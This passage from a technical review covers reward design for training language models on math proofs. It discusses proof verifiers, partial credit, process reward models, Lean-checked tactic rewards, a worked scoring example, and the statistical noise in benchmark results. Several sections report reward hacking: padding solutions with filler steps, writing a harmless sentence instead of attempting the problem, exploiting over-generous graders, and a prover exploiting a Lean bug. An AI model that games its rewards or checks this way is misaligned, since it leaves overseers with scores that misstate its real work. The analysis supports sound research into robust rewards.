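The same audit shows that a good rule for search can be a poor one for training. Requiring 16 full marks out of 16 also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. This only slows a search, because rejected proofs stay in the pool and the system can improve them, but in training each of these rejections would push the policy away from a good proof. By the earlier formula for answer checkers, 1 minus the two error rates, the rule scores 0.18. The original Nemotron model on its own scores 0.46, since it accepted 31.6% of incorrect proofs and rejected 22.8% of correct ones. It would be the better training reward if errors were random, but it would give a policy many more mistakes to exploit. The audit set contained unusually many hard, plausible proofs, so both scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary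 proofs.

### Results, and who marked them

DeepSeekMath-V2's best results come from a long search on each problem, in which one model does all the writing and checking. The model first writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round, it selects the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, and writes one revised proof for every proof-analysis pair, which makes 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

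| Test | Result | Marked by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with part marks on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
| 91 in-house problems, without the search | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's own verifier |

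The best human score on that Putnam contest was 90. The experts marked the proofs long after the contests and were not the official graders. Still, their marks are much better evidence than the comparison on the in-house problems, where a version of the model that had supplied the training reward graded the proofs.

Outside tests broadly support the results. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems at olympiad level and below, DeepSeek's experts gave the model 80.2%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 78.6% from its own run, with 57.7% on the harder half of the problems, compared with 61.9% in DeepSeek's evaluation. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.9% on the full set, apparently without the search and with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The search probably accounts for much of the gap of about 20 points, so the published scores reflect the search as well as the training.

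### Whether partial credit helped

Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model with all-or-nothing marks, or one without the self-assessment reward. Their results therefore show that the full method works, but not how much the half marks or the self-assessment reward contributed.

Moshkov and colleagues copied DeepSeek's design but set the weight of the honesty reward to zero, which indirectly tests whether that reward is needed. Their system officially took part in the 2026 IMO, where the contest's graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The honesty reward is evidently not essential for proofs of this standard. But one of the system's three models had learned to judge proofs differently, by imitating about 236,000 worked verifications. They also kept the half marks, so their result doesn't show whether those are necessary.

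The verifier also missed errors that the official graders caught. Both it and the outside jury, made up of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, put the system's total at about 32 points. The official total was lower because the graders gave only one point on each of two problems where the models had given more. Since the jury missed the errors too, a verifier from a different company would not necessarily have caught them.

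Qu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on finer-grained marks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme out of 7 for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. They first trained the model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B to grade its proofs against the schemes. The table gives the model's percentage scores after each stage.

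| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the gain came from imitation. On ProofBench, reinforcement learning added more than 11 points. It also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems have final answers, even though the reward was for proofs. An experienced marker on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, though the marks from Gemini, which also judged the two proof benchmarks, were sometimes slightly generous. Here too, no run used all-or-nothing marks.

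Finer marks help when a model chooses among finished proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had OpenAI's o3 choose the best of up to 16 proofs, and o3 did much better with marks from 0 to 7 than with verdicts of correct or incorrect. One reason is that two proofs that both pass get the same verdict. This advantage may not carry over to training, where process reward models that chose well have often worked poorly as rewards.

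The marks are also least reliable on hard problems, where partial credit should help most. Most of a policy's proofs on these problems deserve 0 to 3 points out of 7, and *RefGrader* (2025) found that language models tend to mark proofs in that range too high, giving credit for incomplete outlines. A policy trained on such marks could learn to write the kind of outline the grader overrates.

Even experts find seven-point marking difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put errors into solutions to an American olympiad and had two experts mark them. The experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the 48 solutions, although their marks were within a point on 85%. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the human marks as well as the experts agreed with each other. DeepSeek's three-point scale avoids many of these fine distinctions,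 and a verifier trained on noisy seven-point labels would partly learn the noise.

Experiments outside mathematics show that a weak grader can undermine a rubric reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with two graders. GPT-4o-mini's grades matched those of a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of the rubric's criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy's quality peaked at step 200, while with GPT-OSS-120B it was still improving when training ended. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all showed this pattern.

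### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs can be checked without a learned marker. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a series of commands called tactics, and a program checks that they establish the theorem. This gives an all-or-nothing reward much like the answer reward, except that it covers the whole argument. The program checks only the proof of the formal statement, so a mistake in translating the problem into Lean can result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

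Lean also reports which tactic failed. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this to add a reward for each tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each reward and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which names the command. If two proofs in eight succeed, a tactic before the first error in a failed proof ends up with −0.30 and the faulty tactic with −0.35. Partial credit is therefore only a slightly smaller penalty, and the policy can't gain by padding a failed proof with harmless steps, as with Clip.

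The table shows the percentage of problems that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, proved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains contest problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate ones.

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
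| Whole proof, and one penalty for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Whole proof, and a larger penalty from the first error on | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The full method beats the whole-proof reward in three columns and ties in the fourth. On MiniF2F, however, giving every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty did equally well on average, even though that reward contains no information about where the proof went wrong. The improvement there must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the tokens that name tactics. On ProofNet, locating the error added about a point. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with a learned PRM.

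Partial credit may matter more when success is rare. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write programs with machine-checked proofs, and gave credit for each proof obligation that the checker accepted. On one task, the share of held-out problems that passed in full rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, and almost all the early reward came from partial credit. The paper calls this its clearest evidence that partial credit lets training progress when almost no programs pass the checker. But if every attempt had a 3.1% chance of success, 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, so an all-or-nothing reward might also have worked, though more slowly.

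Policies can exploit formal checkers too. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an earlier model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. The paper argues for auditing accepted proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks the finished proof in full detail. Developers can fix such a bug once they find it, but nobody can list all the arguments that a learned verifier would wrongly accept.

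## The same four solutions scored under each reward

The experiments so far used different models, problems and tests, so it is hard to compare the formulas from their results. This section therefore applies every formula to the same solutions. Suppose a policy has written four solutions to one problem and a PRM has scored each step between 0 and 1.

| Solution | Description | PRM scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
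| A | Four steps, right answer | 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 |
| B | A with six filler steps before the last | 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, then 0.95 six times, then 0.9 |
| C | Four steps, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 |
| D | One harmless sentence, no answer | 0.95 |

The scores are invented, but B and D are based on reward hacks that Gao et al. and Cheng et al. saw in real training runs. The next table gives the reward for each whole solution. For A and B, the second number includes an answer reward of 1.

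| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Clip (η = 0.7) | Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.45 / 4.45 | 0.8625 / 1.8625 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 0 / 1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| B | 9.15 / 10.15 | 0.915 / 1.915 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 0 / 1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

### What each formula rewards

The sum rewards padding. B contains no more mathematics than A, yet it earns more than twice as much, even with the answer reward. If the training program subtracts the group's average of 4.44, A's advantage is only +0.01, so the policy learns almost nothing from this concise, correct solution.

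The mean removes the reward for length itself, but filler that scores above the average still raises the mean. Filler helps bad solutions most. Six filler steps scoring 0.95 would raise A's mean by 0.05 but C's by 0.24, because they dilute C's faulty step. Without an answer reward, D has the highest mean of the four.

D also has the highest minimum because its only step is harmless. A and B tie, as they should. Under PURE's softmax version of the minimum, B would still score slightly higher than A, at 0.88 against 0.84.

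Clip gives A, B and D the same process reward. It scores D, which says almost nothing, above C, a failed attempt, because C loses 0.8 and D loses nothing.

Delta gives A and C the same total, the score of the first step, but different returns for the middle steps. Before the answer reward is added, the returns are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0 for A, and 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 for C. Delta therefore needs a separate return for each step. Giving every token the solution's total, as GRPO does with an answer reward, would discard nearly all the information in the PRM's step scores.

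D gets 0 under Delta only because the last step receives no PRM reward. If the policy split D into two harmless sentences scoring 0.95 each, the total would be 0.95, slightly more than C's. Clipping before applying Delta removes this gain and gives C's second step a return of −0.5.

### How much the answer should count

Changing the weight on the answer reward can't put A above B, because both answers are right. Under the sum, a wrong solution with enough filler steps can outscore A even if that weight is large. With six filler steps, C would earn 7.9. A earns 8.45 if a right answer is worth 5 points, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but a seventh filler step would take C to 8.85.

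The weight matters more for the choice between trying and giving up. Suppose an attempt produces A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and the policy can instead write D. With an answer reward of *w*, trying has the higher average reward under the minimum if

$$p(0.8+w)+(1-p)\,0.2>0.95,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{0.75}{0.6+w}$$

The same calculation for the mean and for Clip gives the following break-even chances of success.

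| Answer reward | Mean | Minimum | Clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 97% | Never worth trying | 89% |
| 1 | 30% | 47% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 13% | 14% |

The first row corresponds to an answer reward of 1 on a tenth of the problems, if the policy can't tell which ones. Under the minimum, with these scores, even a policy that always succeeded would earn more by writing D. In the last row, trying is worthwhile on most problems a policy has a realistic chance of solving.

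These averages are for a policy that sometimes gets the right answer. In a group with no right answers, the answer reward is 0 for every rollout, whatever its weight, so only the process reward distinguishes the rollouts. In a group of seven copies of C and one of D, the mean, the minimum and Clip would each train the policy to write D.

This problem may have occurred in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which trained a policy with *DeepSeekMath*'s step-reward version of GRPO and a frozen Qwen PRM. The policy almost stopped boxing its answers, doing so in about one of every 200 solutions, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the answer reward did not help, and accuracy ended at 4.0%. Once almost no solution contains an answer that the checker can find, the answer reward is the same for nearly every rollout and cancels out. Using the same PRM only as a baseline for the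 answer reward did no harm, but accuracy was no better than with the answer reward alone.

### What gating repairs

If the process reward counts only when the answer is right, C and D both get 0 and the reward for giving up disappears. The rule also gives sound solutions more reward than lucky ones. If C's faulty reasoning had reached the right answer, its gated reward under the minimum would be 1.2, compared with 1.8 for A.

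But gating doesn't fix how the step scores are combined. B still beats A under the sum and the mean. When every rollout is correct, all of them pass the gate, and the PRM scores alone determine which are reinforced. A policy could then raise its minimum step score by merging A's four steps into one that scores 0.9. Gating also removes partial credit, so C gets no more reward than D despite its sound first step.

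PROF's filter, which keeps correct solutions with high average step scores and wrong ones with low averages, would keep B over A and C over D. The update would exclude D and so would not discourage it. PROGRS centres the scores of wrong solutions, but D would still score 0.2 above their average and C 0.2 below, even before PROGRS applies its penalty for uneven scores.

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, and multiplies the step scores. C therefore scores 0.054 and D scores 0.95, which strongly favours giving up. Its policies didn't collapse this way, probably because the answer reward still applied to every group with a right answer. The four solutions show which incentives a reward creates, but whether a policy finds and follows them depends on the rest of its training.

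### Why the published gains cannot be ranked

The designs can't be ranked fairly by their published gains, because those gains are measured against different baselines. PROF's largest gain is over a blend of PRM and answer rewards that did worse than answer rewards alone. The 7-point lead of progress rewards may be over a learned ORM, while PURE and PRIME report leads over an exact answer check. PRIME also had a known answer for every training problem, whereas PURE's best run had one for a tenth of them. A method that needs few known answers can be useful even if it gains less.

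Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the reward. Using only the answer reward, Gao and colleagues divided a batch of 8,192 rollouts in three ways. Sampled accuracy on MATH was 27.05% with eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, 26.63% with four to each of 2,048, and 25.82% with one to each of 8,192. The gap between the highest and the lowest is about as large as the gain from adding their PRM with Clip and Delta. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, doubling the learning rate of answer-only training lowered the score by 3.4 points.

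A gain can also disappear when the rest of the training improves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated final success rate from 52% to 61%. But removing that change from the paper's best recipe, which combined several improvements, made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model. A process reward that helps plain GRPO might likewise add nothing to a better-tuned version.

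Most of the policies come from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorised problems by showing models only the first 80% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama model. On AIME 2025, a newer test, both scored zero. AIME problems are much harder and the Llama model is weaker, so memorisation may not explain the whole contrast. But a model that has never seen a problem should rarely answer it correctly without the end of the question.

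### Tests of 30 or 40 problems

A single problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that controls token sampling, and reported that scores on the small contest sets varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same test on different computers changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

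The effect on published claims can be large. Open-RS3, a model trained with a cosine length reward, had a reported AIME 2024 score of 46.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% over ten runs, and Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% over 32 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured 28.7% for the model Open-RS3 was trained from, so the gain was about one point rather than the 18 points implied by the reported score.

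Another problem with AMC23 is that two different tests share the name. The usual version has 40 problems, but *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses one with 83. PRIME's published score of 57.8% fits the larger version, where it equals 48 right answers out of 83. The PURE paper nevertheless lists that score beside scores from the 40-problem version.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested PRIME and two policies trained with answer rewards alone, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero. All three are based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation across test runs.

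| Benchmark | SimpleRL-Zoo | Oat-Zero | PRIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 17.8 ± 2.2 |
| AMC23 | 62.2 ± 3.6 | 66.2 ± 3.6 | 63.0 ± 3.9 |
| MATH-500 | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.1 ± 0.1 |
| Minerva Math | 30.1 ± 2.8 | 34.4 ± 1.4 | 37.5 ± 1.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3 ± 0.6 | 43.8 ± 1.1 | 43.9 ± 0.3 |
| Average of all five | 46.2 | 50.4 | 48.5 |
| Average without AIME and AMC23 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

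Oat-Zero leads on all five benchmarks taken together, and PRIME leads on the three larger ones. The PURE paper reports an AIME score of 26.7% for PRIME, almost nine points higher than the score here, but PRIME's scores on the three larger sets differ by less than two points. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that imitation generalises better, but they wrongly count PRIME among the models trained by imitation, even though its last training stage was reinforcement learning.

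Averaging many attempts at each problem makes a contest score steadier. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a standard error on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.7 with 64. *TGRL* (2026), with 16 attempts per problem, still found standard deviations of 1 to 4 points between repeated tests of the same model.

Choosing the best checkpoint also biases scores upward. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gives 10 for each run of a Qwen Math model and 20 for each run of Qwen2.5-7B. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their average scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 would look 1.5 points better than a typical one, and the best of 20 would look 1.9 points better. The bias largely cancels when both models in a comparison are chosen this way, but not when one comes from another paper that reports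 its final checkpoint.

### Repeating the training

Measuring how much a result varies between training runs requires repeating the whole run with different seeds, not just testing one model many times. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) did this for ordinary GRPO, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) did it for a version that encourages shorter solutions. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

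| Source | Model | Runs | AIME | AMC | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Momentum for Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | 1.4 | – | 0.4 |
| *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | – | – | 1.4 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | Qwen-4B | 3 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

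Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Runs that solved two, three and three of the 30 problems would produce the 1.9 points in the second row.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how results from a single seed can mislead. It compared its method with GRPO on AIME problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three seeds. On a single attempt, the new method led by 1.0 point with the seed used for the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. It led with all three seeds when the model had 256 attempts at each problem.

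Averages over several benchmarks are more stable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averaged results over six benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem, and found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points between training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* repeated its much larger training run three times and adopted a margin of ±2 points for the estimated final success rate.

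The number of runs needed to detect a gain grows quickly as the gain shrinks. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each reward needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gain. With σ = 5, roughly the AIME figure for Qwen-4B in the table above, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per reward, and a 2-point gain takes 100. With σ = 0.5, as for the six-benchmark averages, four runs would be enough to detect a 1-point gain. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues report no repeats of their main comparisons.
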